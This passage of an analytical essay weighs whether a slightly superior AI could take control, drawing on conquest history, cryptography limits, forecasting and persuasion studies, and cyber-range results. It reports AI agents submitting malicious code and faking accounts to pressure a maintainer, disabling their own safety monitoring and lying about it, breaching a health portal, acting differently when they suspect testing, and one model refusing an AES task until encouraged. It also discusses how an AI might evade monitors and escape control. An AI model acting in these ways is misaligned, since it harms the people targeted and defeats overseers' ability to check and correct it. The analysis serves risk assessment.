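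Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. Smaller targets were not always easier. The Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. His weapons were much like those of Cortés, but he had no local allies like the Tlaxcaltecs, who fed Cortés's men and fought alongside them. The successful conquests show that a small group can win with other people's resources, so what it owns at the start is a poor guide to the result. They don't show that a slight edge in cunning was enough, because the Spaniards also benefited from horses, steel, disease and existing wars.

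Unlike the Aztecs, people with AI of their own would not face an opponent with a monopoly on the new technology, but they could be just as divided. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the advisers end up ruling the winners. He adds that if many AI systems existed and people controlled most of them, one that was only somewhat better than the rest might still take over. It would need to find an ally like Tlaxcala, perhaps a government losing a war or a company close to bankruptcy.

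Such an ally would not have to be stupid. The Tlaxcaltecs defeated their old enemy and, as Carballo notes, spent the rest of the century arguing for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic". They had expected the kind of empire they knew, which taxed its subjects but mostly left them to run their own affairs, but Spain ruled more directly. A government that accepted help from an AI could similarly misjudge what its new partner would want after the war. Its own AI might warn it of the danger, but the government could still decide that the enemy at its border was more urgent.

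## What no advantage can buy, and ways around it

Some things would be impossible for an AI however many allies, computers or good plans it had. Mathematics rules out a few of them and physics others. But people also call a code "unbreakable" when they only mean that nobody has broken it yet, and the difference began to matter in 2026.

### A cipher that no computer can break

The one-time pad is a very simple cipher. The sender and receiver share a secret key of random bits (0s and 1s) that is as long as the message, and they use it only once. The sender compares each bit of the message with the matching bit of the key and writes 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The receiver recovers the message by doing the same with the encrypted text and the key.

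Suppose a general can send one of four orders, each two bits long. A spy intercepts the encrypted text 01 and works out which key would have produced it from each order:

| Order | Key that turns it into 01 |
|---|---|
| 00 (retreat) | 01 |
| 01 (wait) | 00 |
| 10 (send supplies) | 11 |
| 11 (attack) | 10 |

Every order fits exactly one key, and the four keys are equally likely. The chance of seeing 01 is therefore ¼ whatever the general ordered. If the spy already thought there was a 70% chance of an attack, she should still think so:

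P(attack, given 01) = (0.7 × ¼) / ¼ = 0.7

More computing power wouldn't help her, because the encrypted text contains no information about the order, and no mind of any kind could read the message from it alone. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the general proof in 1949.

Shannon also proved that the key has to be at least as long as the message. Suppose the general saves effort by using one random bit twice, so the key is either 00 or 11. The spy who sees 01 knows the order was 01 or 10, so the general is neither attacking nor retreating. Using the same pad for two messages is also a mistake, because comparing the two encrypted texts reveals where the messages differ. Soviet intelligence reused some of its pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read some of the messages.

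The proof covers only secrecy. Without breaking the cipher, an enemy who guesses that the order is to attack can change both bits of the encrypted text from 01 to 10. The receiver, using the correct key of 10, then reads 00 and retreats.

### Ciphers that depend on unproven guesses

People can't exchange a pad with every shop and website they use, so almost all modern encryption relies on short keys. An attacker could in principle try every key, but a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the time, so an attacker gains almost nothing from being somewhat faster or richer. Even if the attacker gets a thousand times more computing power, the defender can cancel the advantage by adding ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

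A better idea could help it a great deal, though. Nobody has proved that trying every key is the fastest possible attack. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, finding a key would be roughly as easy as checking one. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't rule out a faster attack, since a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in the cases that a cipher uses.

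Cryptographers therefore often use "provably secure" in a weaker sense. For many schemes, they can prove that a fast attack could also be used to solve a specific mathematical problem quickly (Hurst, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026). But nobody knows for certain how hard those problems are. For RSA, a widely used scheme from the 1970s, even the link between the attack and the problem is uncertain. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that RSA "probably" depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem people have studied for about 350 years.

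Symmetric ciphers are probably safer than public-key cryptography. In a symmetric cipher, both sides share one secret key, and designers can scramble the message in any way that is fast and hard to reverse without the key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without sharing a secret first, but it needs a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, except for someone who knows a hidden shortcut. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, points out that only a handful of known mathematical problems have these properties. He thinks too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain to be found.

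If every public-key scheme failed, symmetric ciphers might still work. Governments and banks could send keys by courier, as they did before the 1970s, but someone buying shoes from an unfamiliar website would have no easy way to protect her card number. Breaking a public-key scheme would be a remarkable achievement, but it would only show that an unproven mathematical assumption was wrong.

### What AI found in 2026

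Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that public-key encryption rests on "shaky math assumptions" that AI might overturn. By then, AI had weakened one proposed scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Mythos model attacked HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for a future US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

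Green finds it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had. This supports the one-step claim, because experts in the field had missed something they already had the means to find. But the search was expensive, and the system could work without a break, so the result doesn't show that the model understood the problem better than the experts did.

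The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer. The model first refused to try, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for it to find anything. After a researcher encouraged it, it found a way to attack seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster than before. The attack is still useless in practice because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, a 32-digit number.

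The table separates proposed schemes from those in current use. "Post-quantum" schemes are designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one.

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | What AI helped to find | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Candidate, not in use | An attack that halves its key strength | Its keys would have to be twice as long, which removes much of its appeal |
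| AES-128 | In use almost everywhere | A faster attack on 7 of its 10 rounds | None on the full cipher |
| LEA | Standard for low-power devices | An attack on 13 of its 24 rounds that takes less than an hour | None on the full cipher |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Current post-quantum standards | A theoretical attack using a quantum computer | None so far |
| Undisclosed | In use on the internet | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | A faster move to post-quantum schemes |

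The attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA caused alarm when Anthropic published it on 30 November. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a kind of quantum computer that doesn't yet exist. Three other papers Anthropic released with it supported the security of such schemes. A panel of cryptographers expected researchers to make the attack more efficient, but couldn't say whether it would ever become practical.

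The undisclosed findings are more serious. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US agencies also denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, that the post-quantum standards didn't share them, and that Anthropic's papers of 30 November were unrelated.

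The companies didn't name the schemes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA told operators to look for them in their systems but still accepted RSA and larger curves as a temporary measure. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred RSA and larger curves. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was more pessimistic about RSA. He had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

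So at least one assumption behind cryptography in current use is weaker than experts believed, though the public can't tell which one or by how much. The full AES cipher and the post-quantum standards remain unbroken. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) also reports rumours in late November that AI was close to solving P versus NP, but none of that week's announcements included such a result.

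Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. Fortunately, the companies warned the government about these weaknesses before anyone was known to have used the attack. A hostile AI that made the same discovery would have strong reason to keep it secret. In the Second World War, Britain read many German messages for years because the Germans kept trusting their Enigma machines. A weakness can be worth far more to an attacker if it stays secret, even if finding it took an idea only slightly better than the other side's.

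Replacing a cipher also takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the US government has given federal agencies until 2030. New ciphers can't protect messages that an opponent has already copied. This hardly matters for most people. Bellovin isn't worried that someone might read his Amazon purchases in 75 years, but the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for at least that long.

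### Proofs about machines

Barak and Edelman hoped that people could use AI to write software with mathematical proofs of its security. Such proofs can rule out many common errors, but each one starts from a description of the machine that runs the program.

Yudkowsky imagines engineers proving that a program will never write to a certain part of a computer's memory. Their proof covers all the software and even the layout of the transistors. He argues that a superintelligence inside the program could still change that memory. The proof assumes that transistors behave normally, but heavy use of one part of a memory chip can disturb the electric charge in the part next to it and change the bits stored there. Human researchers discovered this effect, known as Rowhammer, and showed that attackers could use it to take over computers.

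The theorem is still true in such a case, but it describes a slightly different machine from the real one. No advantage can make a valid theorem false, but finding where the real machine differs from the theorem takes only knowledge and patience. Engineers can also prove the wrong thing. A proof that a payment program never sends more than the account holds doesn't stop it from sending the whole balance to a thief who has the password.

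Still, exploiting the physics of a chip is harder than exploiting a programmer's mistake. Chip makers can also respond by changing the design or checking memory for errors. These proofs could remove many of the easy openings that an AI with a small edge would otherwise use, though they don't make a system impossible to break into.

### Losing a secret without losing the cipher

Most secrets leak without anyone breaking a cipher. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, researchers recovered a phone's 378-bit secret key by filming a small light. A computer's power draw varies slightly as it calculates with its key, which can make a power light flicker too faintly for anyone to see. The researchers pointed an iPhone at the power light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with the charging Samsung phone that held the key.

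Other researchers made a computer with no network connection send out radio signals that a nearby mobile phone picked up. They did this by varying how the computer used its memory. Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue that people are too quick to call something impossible when they can't see how to do it. He is writing about superintelligence, but his point applies just as well to a small advantage, because the people who did these things were ordinary experts.

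Both demonstrations needed favourable conditions. In one, the phone had to keep using its key for about an hour within sight of a suitable camera. In the other, the radio signals reached only a phone that the researchers had already altered. An AI in a distant data centre would need to control a device in the right room. The demonstrations show that an isolated computer may be less isolated than its owner thinks, but they don't show that an AI could get into any computer it chose.

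Programming errors offer an easier route. Anthropic reports that Mythos found flaws in several major encryption libraries before it found the weakness in HAWK. These flaws were mistakes programmers had made in using sound ciphers. An attacker can also read a message before the sender encrypts it or after the receiver decrypts it.

Branwen's argument that an agent can replace a hard problem with an easier one applies to codebreaking too. Intelligence agencies employ some of the world's best codebreakers, but they also recruit insiders, hide microphones and break into computers. Moscow didn't have to break American ciphers to get the secrets that Hanssen and Ames sold it.

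A stronger cipher doesn't reduce the risk that someone with access to a secret will leak it. Suppose 500 employees can read a secret file, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Halving the number of people with access lowers it to 39%.

An AI might also persuade someone to help it. Yudkowsky has played a confined AI in role-playing games and talked some players into letting him out. He hasn't published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether he found a weakness that many people share or just tailored his arguments to a few willing opponents. One reader thought the question was out of date, since people now give AI systems their account passwords without any persuasion.

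### Limits on prediction

Yudkowsky accepts that even a superintelligence would have some limits. He doesn't think it could cross the space between galaxies much faster than light, partly because aliens who could do so would probably have filled the universe before humans evolved. Readers objected that life might be very rare. He is less convinced that tiny factories can't copy themselves, because single-celled algae, some little more than a thousandth of a millimetre across, already do so using sunlight. But the existence of algae doesn't show that anyone could design such a factory to order.

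Limits on prediction would matter in a struggle on Earth, though the speed of light rarely would. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts, argues that even an agent with unlimited computing power couldn't make detailed long-range forecasts of chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, for example, a weather forecast is a worse guide than the historical average for the place and date.

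A simple model shows why greater precision helps so little. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *d* days, its size after *t* days is:

error = *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about a thousand times its original size. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only another ten days, and a million times more precisely adds twenty. The same arithmetic applies to the length of a cryptographic key, so in both cases a large advantage in resources brings only a small gain.

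Better instruments can't remove the error completely either. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it affects things people can see. But Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might predict general patterns, much as people know January will be colder than July without knowing the weather on a given day. They also note that individual nerve cells can behave chaotically. How much this affects a whole brain is unsettled, but they think it probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

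Readers replied that a good planner doesn't need such predictions. Nobody can say where a pinball will be after many bounces, but an expert keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. People cope with the weather by building roofs that work in rain or sunshine. Someone with access to a superintelligence could ask it for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A swindler who sends the same message to a million people likewise doesn't need to predict how any one of them will respond. If one in a thousand replies, he has a thousand victims.

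Another reader argued that chaos makes a system easier to control, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. This is right in principle, but the planner has to know the system precisely enough to choose the push. Others pointed out that an early nudge may achieve nothing if people keep correcting their course or make some of their choices at random. An AI would therefore usually have to keep watching and intervening. One reader found this mildly reassuring, because someone an AI had been manipulating might recover by spending time in the countryside without a phone.

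The limit on prediction therefore seriously hinders a plan that depends on a particular minister making a particular remark next year, but it hinders an AI that works in short steps much less. Because of this limit, the AI also gains more from regular contact with people, and its opponents gain more from cutting off that contact.

### Whom the limits protect

Hard limits can also work against the weaker side. If copies of a hostile AI shared one-time pads, people couldn't read their messages either, however many computers they had. Chaos would also make it harder for people to foresee the results of the AI's actions. A limit helps people only when they have built their defences around it in advance, for example by keeping a vital key on paper in a safe, or by using dice to decide which accounts to inspect.

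Even then, the one-time pad guarantees only that nobody can learn an order from the encrypted text. The general's assistant could still leak it. Spies and thieves already get around ciphers, and an AI slightly better than they are could do the same.

The limits can force an AI to take risks. If it can't work out a secret by itself, it has to approach an employee, take over a device or search for a mistake in somebody's software. Each gives people a chance to notice. Good ciphers are therefore most useful to an organisation that also watches its staff and machines closely enough to catch an intruder trying to get around the encryption.

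## What AI systems have shown so far

An AI that has to get around a cipher instead of breaking it needs to be able to predict what people will do, persuade them, break into computers and hide its activities. Tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on each of these abilities. The results are much more uneven than in mathematics, where AI is well ahead of people.

### Forecasting: level with the best people

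A forecaster's hit rate means little by itself, because anyone can predict that the sun will rise tomorrow. As Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the only useful test is to compare forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this several times a year with a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built around language models. Typical questions ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. The bots' score on each question is:

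score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

Suppose the professionals gave a 70% chance to something that then happened. If the bots gave it 57%, they score about −20. If they gave it 69.8%, they score about −0.3. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score in each comparison since 2024:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
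|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points, so either team might really have been a few points better, but a 20-point gap would have been obvious. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

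The bots seem to use familiar forecasting methods. Metaculus's own bots work much as superforecasters do. They search the news, then follow a short set of instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not come about. They do this five times and combine the answers. In the spring round, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots that season.

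Adding more bots didn't help. In the summer, a combined forecast from all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. This is relevant to Karnofsky's argument from numbers, because many mediocre copies may be worth less than a few good ones.

AI has also won an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second. No AI had won the cup before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best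 human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The winner in a large field usually needs some luck as well as skill, so the comparison between teams is better evidence of how AI compares with people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports results that support the same conclusion, from a separate benchmark that the institute runs. Part of that benchmark uses questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the current price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore match the best human forecasters and still be unable to make money from forecasting, which would matter if it needed funds.

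Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disagrees that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* reports that language models haven't equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though the firm admits the sample is small. In one example, its forecasters hardly changed their forecasts after prominent news, because the US Federal Reserve had given no signal of its own, and they were right. An AI that relies on market prices would have changed its forecast with the market. The firm also cites professional forecasters' large leads on Metaculus, but those leads date from before 2026. Its complaint that the questions are all short-term is harder to dismiss.

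The tests also leave out conditional forecasts, the kind a schemer would need most. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the remaining challenges, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A planner has to make this kind of forecast about every move, for instance whether a minister will become more suspicious if an approach comes through his brother-in-law. An AI could be excellent at estimating what will happen anyway and still be poor at estimating the effects of its own actions.

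Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting. The results so far fit that prediction, although the bots almost closed the gap in about a year. For now their clearest advantage is price. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A bot can answer questions all day, so an organisation that could never afford superforecasters can now get forecasts of similar quality on hundreds of small decisions. This is an advantage over most people and companies, but not over the best forecasters.

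### Persuasion: more facts, delivered faster

Early comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined them and found that differences in context explained much of the disagreement. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could beat people who had a financial incentive to persuade. But most of the human persuaders in this research were ordinary online workers, whom a skilled campaigner might also have beaten.

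In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) chose much stronger opponents. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned persuader, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

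The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, were paid for their research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how many points each group moved people on the 100-point scale.

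| Persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they used about 50% more facts, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. After allowing for luck, the researchers found that none of the 275 human persuaders matched the AI's average.

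Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various human groups. The AI was clearly more persuasive, but more than half of the opponents still didn't support the proposal after talking to it.

The researchers slowed the AI down to find out where its lead came from. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When they made it write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Groups that made more claims also wrote more words, so this figure can't prove that the claims caused the effect, but the slowed-down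 AI is good evidence that quantity and speed did.

The AI's advantage therefore came from doing an ordinary thing, giving people reasons, much faster than anyone can type. Even so, an AI that ties with champion debaters at their own pace is already a very good persuader, and it can work at that level in thousands of conversations at once.

An earlier and larger set of trials compared models with one another rather than with people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Methods that appeal to a person's values or use storytelling did less well, and some did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. Giving the model information about the individual added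 less than half a point on average. The number of claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is evidence against the popular idea that AI persuades people by studying each one and finding the argument he can't resist. But the trials covered only political opinions. A blackmailer or swindler might gain much more from personal details, since he needs to know what his victim fears or wants.

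More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 trials, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, and 78% otherwise. But false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 trials, the share of a persuader's writing that was false had almost no relation to whether the other person suspected lying. A persuader would therefore gain no natural advantage from being honest with such an audience, and would run little risk of being caught lying during the conversation.

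The last of the 2026 experiments measured what people did as well as what they thought. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would be better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving pennies to a good cause is a weak test of that, although it is a closer test than changing an opinion on a policy.

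Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. To keep political support, an AI would have to keep talking to the same people, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or stop working. The fading hardly matters when the AI needs to persuade someone only once, for example to get a password from an employee.

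These people also had little reason to resist. They had volunteered for a study, nothing they cared about depended on their answers, and no colleague was telling them to be careful. The persuader was a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared answers, which might have made up for some of their disadvantage in speed. A suspicious organisation could also reduce AI's speed advantage by limiting how much an outsider can send its staff, or by making staff wait a day before agreeing to anything.

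### Breaking into a network that nobody is defending

Among tasks with real victims, AI has improved most visibly at cyberattacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reports that two OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models did original security research during the attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

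An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. This is closer to the pattern in mathematics than in forecasting, as one would expect if AI pulls ahead first at tasks whose results are easy to check.

Human specialists also do original research into security flaws, but none offers the same work for $168. The models were therefore both skilled and much cheaper, but the result doesn't show how they would compare with an excellent human team that had plenty of time.

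The conditions also favoured the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict them, so the results reflect what the models are able to do rather than what a criminal could do with the public versions. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, so the test didn't show that they could have gained that access themselves.

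The absence of defenders matters most for the one-step claim. Suppose an intrusion takes 30 steps, and security staff have a 5% chance of detecting and removing the intruder at each step. The chance of completing all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so an intruder who never fails on an undefended network would fail about four times in five against these staff.

Whether that is reassuring depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. A criminal who spends $168 on each attempt and succeeds 21% of the time pays about $780 for each company he gets into. He can fail most of the time and keep going, as long as nobody arrests him. An AI that people would shut down the first time they caught it can't use this method. Cheap intrusion therefore helps a human attacker, or an AI that has already escaped its owners' control, more than an AI that still has to seem trustworthy.

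### A $6.3 billion theft with a small part for AI

The largest theft of 2026 was very different from the institute's test. In late October, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). According to Futurism's November account of Binance's investigation, the thieves had prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and, at one stage, hijacking an AI tool.

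Observers disagree about how important the tool was. Accounts of the theft featured it prominently, but the security executive Ori Segal thinks the rest of the operation needed no AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) quotes him as saying, "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI." In his view, it was new that the victim had AI, since the tool belonged to Binance.

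If Segal is right, the theft is mainly evidence about people. A patient group that knew well how companies hire staff achieved far more than any AI is known to have achieved alone. Its methods depended more on operational skill than on brilliance. Interviewing for a job is ordinary, and a candidate who wants the job has a reason to be helpful.

The case still bears on AI because the tool already had inside access. As earlier sections described, Hanssen and Ames gained more from their positions than from their cunning, and companies are now giving similar positions to software. An attacker who takes control of a trusted AI tool gets its access without having to earn anyone's trust. A hostile AI in the same position would have that access without hijacking anything.

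The Binance theft also shows that a loss can be very large without being decisive. Stolen money may be impossible to recover once thieves have moved it, but stealing from one exchange doesn't put them in charge of anyone.

### Deception that somebody noticed

The clearest case of an AI manipulating a real person comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a computer security task with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

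Its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), describes replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

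The trick was old. Before 2024, somebody spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used piece of software, while several other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow and needed help. The newcomer eventually got the power to approve changes and hid a back door in the program. An engineer discovered it after noticing that logging in took about half a second longer than usual. Mythos 5 used the same kind of pressure without first spending two years as a helpful colleague. It made the deception faster and more convenient, but the human attacker showed far more patience.

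People found out what the model did because the institute was running it and could replay the whole scenario. The maintainer saw only some code and some messages from strangers. A deceptive AI whose operators can inspect its every action is in a much weaker position than Hanssen was, however cunning it is. If an AI were running on computers that nobody was watching, its opponents would see only as much as the maintainer did.

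By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one case in June, an agent broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

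The three-month gap suggests that the portal's own security didn't raise the alarm, or at least not clearly enough for anyone to trace the cause. If so, the target didn't notice the agent, and the company that operated it exposed it. Exposure by its operator doesn't show that the agent lacked the skill to get past an opponent, as detection by the target would have.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases that are closer to deliberate concealment. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The denial was a poor lie because the company could check it against other evidence, and a skilled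 liar would have found out what the company already knew before choosing a story.

Some of the AI agents that people have caught may not have been hiding anything. An agent that persists too hard with a task it believes it should finish has no reason to hide what it did, so catching it provides little evidence of how well it could have hidden it. This is one reason why the fact that people keep catching AI systems doesn't show that the systems are bad at hiding things.

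The published cases, like lists of famous human deceivers, leave out whatever nobody noticed. If OpenAI's monitoring catches 95% of serious misbehaviour, there is probably about one undetected case in addition to the 19 known ones, but if it catches half, there are probably about 19. We can't tell which rate is closer to the truth from the number of known cases, and better monitoring would raise that number even if the agents behaved no worse. A company could better estimate the share it catches by planting harmless examples of misbehaviour in its own systems and counting how many its monitors found.

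Later tests are harder to interpret for another reason. When the institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have better aims, or they may behave better when they suspect someone is watching. People also behave better when they think they are being watched, and doing so takes little operational skill. But if this explains part of the improvement, an AI could pass many tests and still act differently when it believed the situation was real.

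### Contests that nobody has run

No published trial has pitted an AI for months against alert people who have their own AI tools. A real campaign to gain control of an institution would be this kind of contest, and several of the results so far could come out differently under those conditions.

In the persuasion trials, for example, each person heard only one persuader. A minister or a voter normally hears from the other side as well. If both sides had an AI that could produce 37 claims in a conversation, neither would have the speed advantage that beat the debaters, and the result might depend on who had the better case, whom the listener already trusted, or who spoke last. Researchers could test this by having each person hear from two opposing persuaders, one slightly more capable than the other, over several weeks.

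Network defenders could use the same models as attackers to find flaws first, but they also have to install the fixes without interrupting the company's work. The institute's test had no defenders, so its results can't show which side gains more when both have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

A small advantage would also be hard to measure. Suppose an AI has a 100-point Elo lead over its opponents and therefore wins 64% of contests that can't end in a draw. Researchers would need about 100 contests to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that the two sides weren't equal. If the AI won only 55% of the time, they would need about 780.

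Running 780 contests is feasible for attacks on a simulated network. At $168 a run, the attacker's side would cost about $131,000, and several contests could run at the same time. But if each contest were a six-month attempt to gain influence over a government department, running 780 of them one after another would take 390 years. Researchers could shorten the contests or have people play the officials, but those people would then have less time to grow suspicious, compare notes and tighten security.
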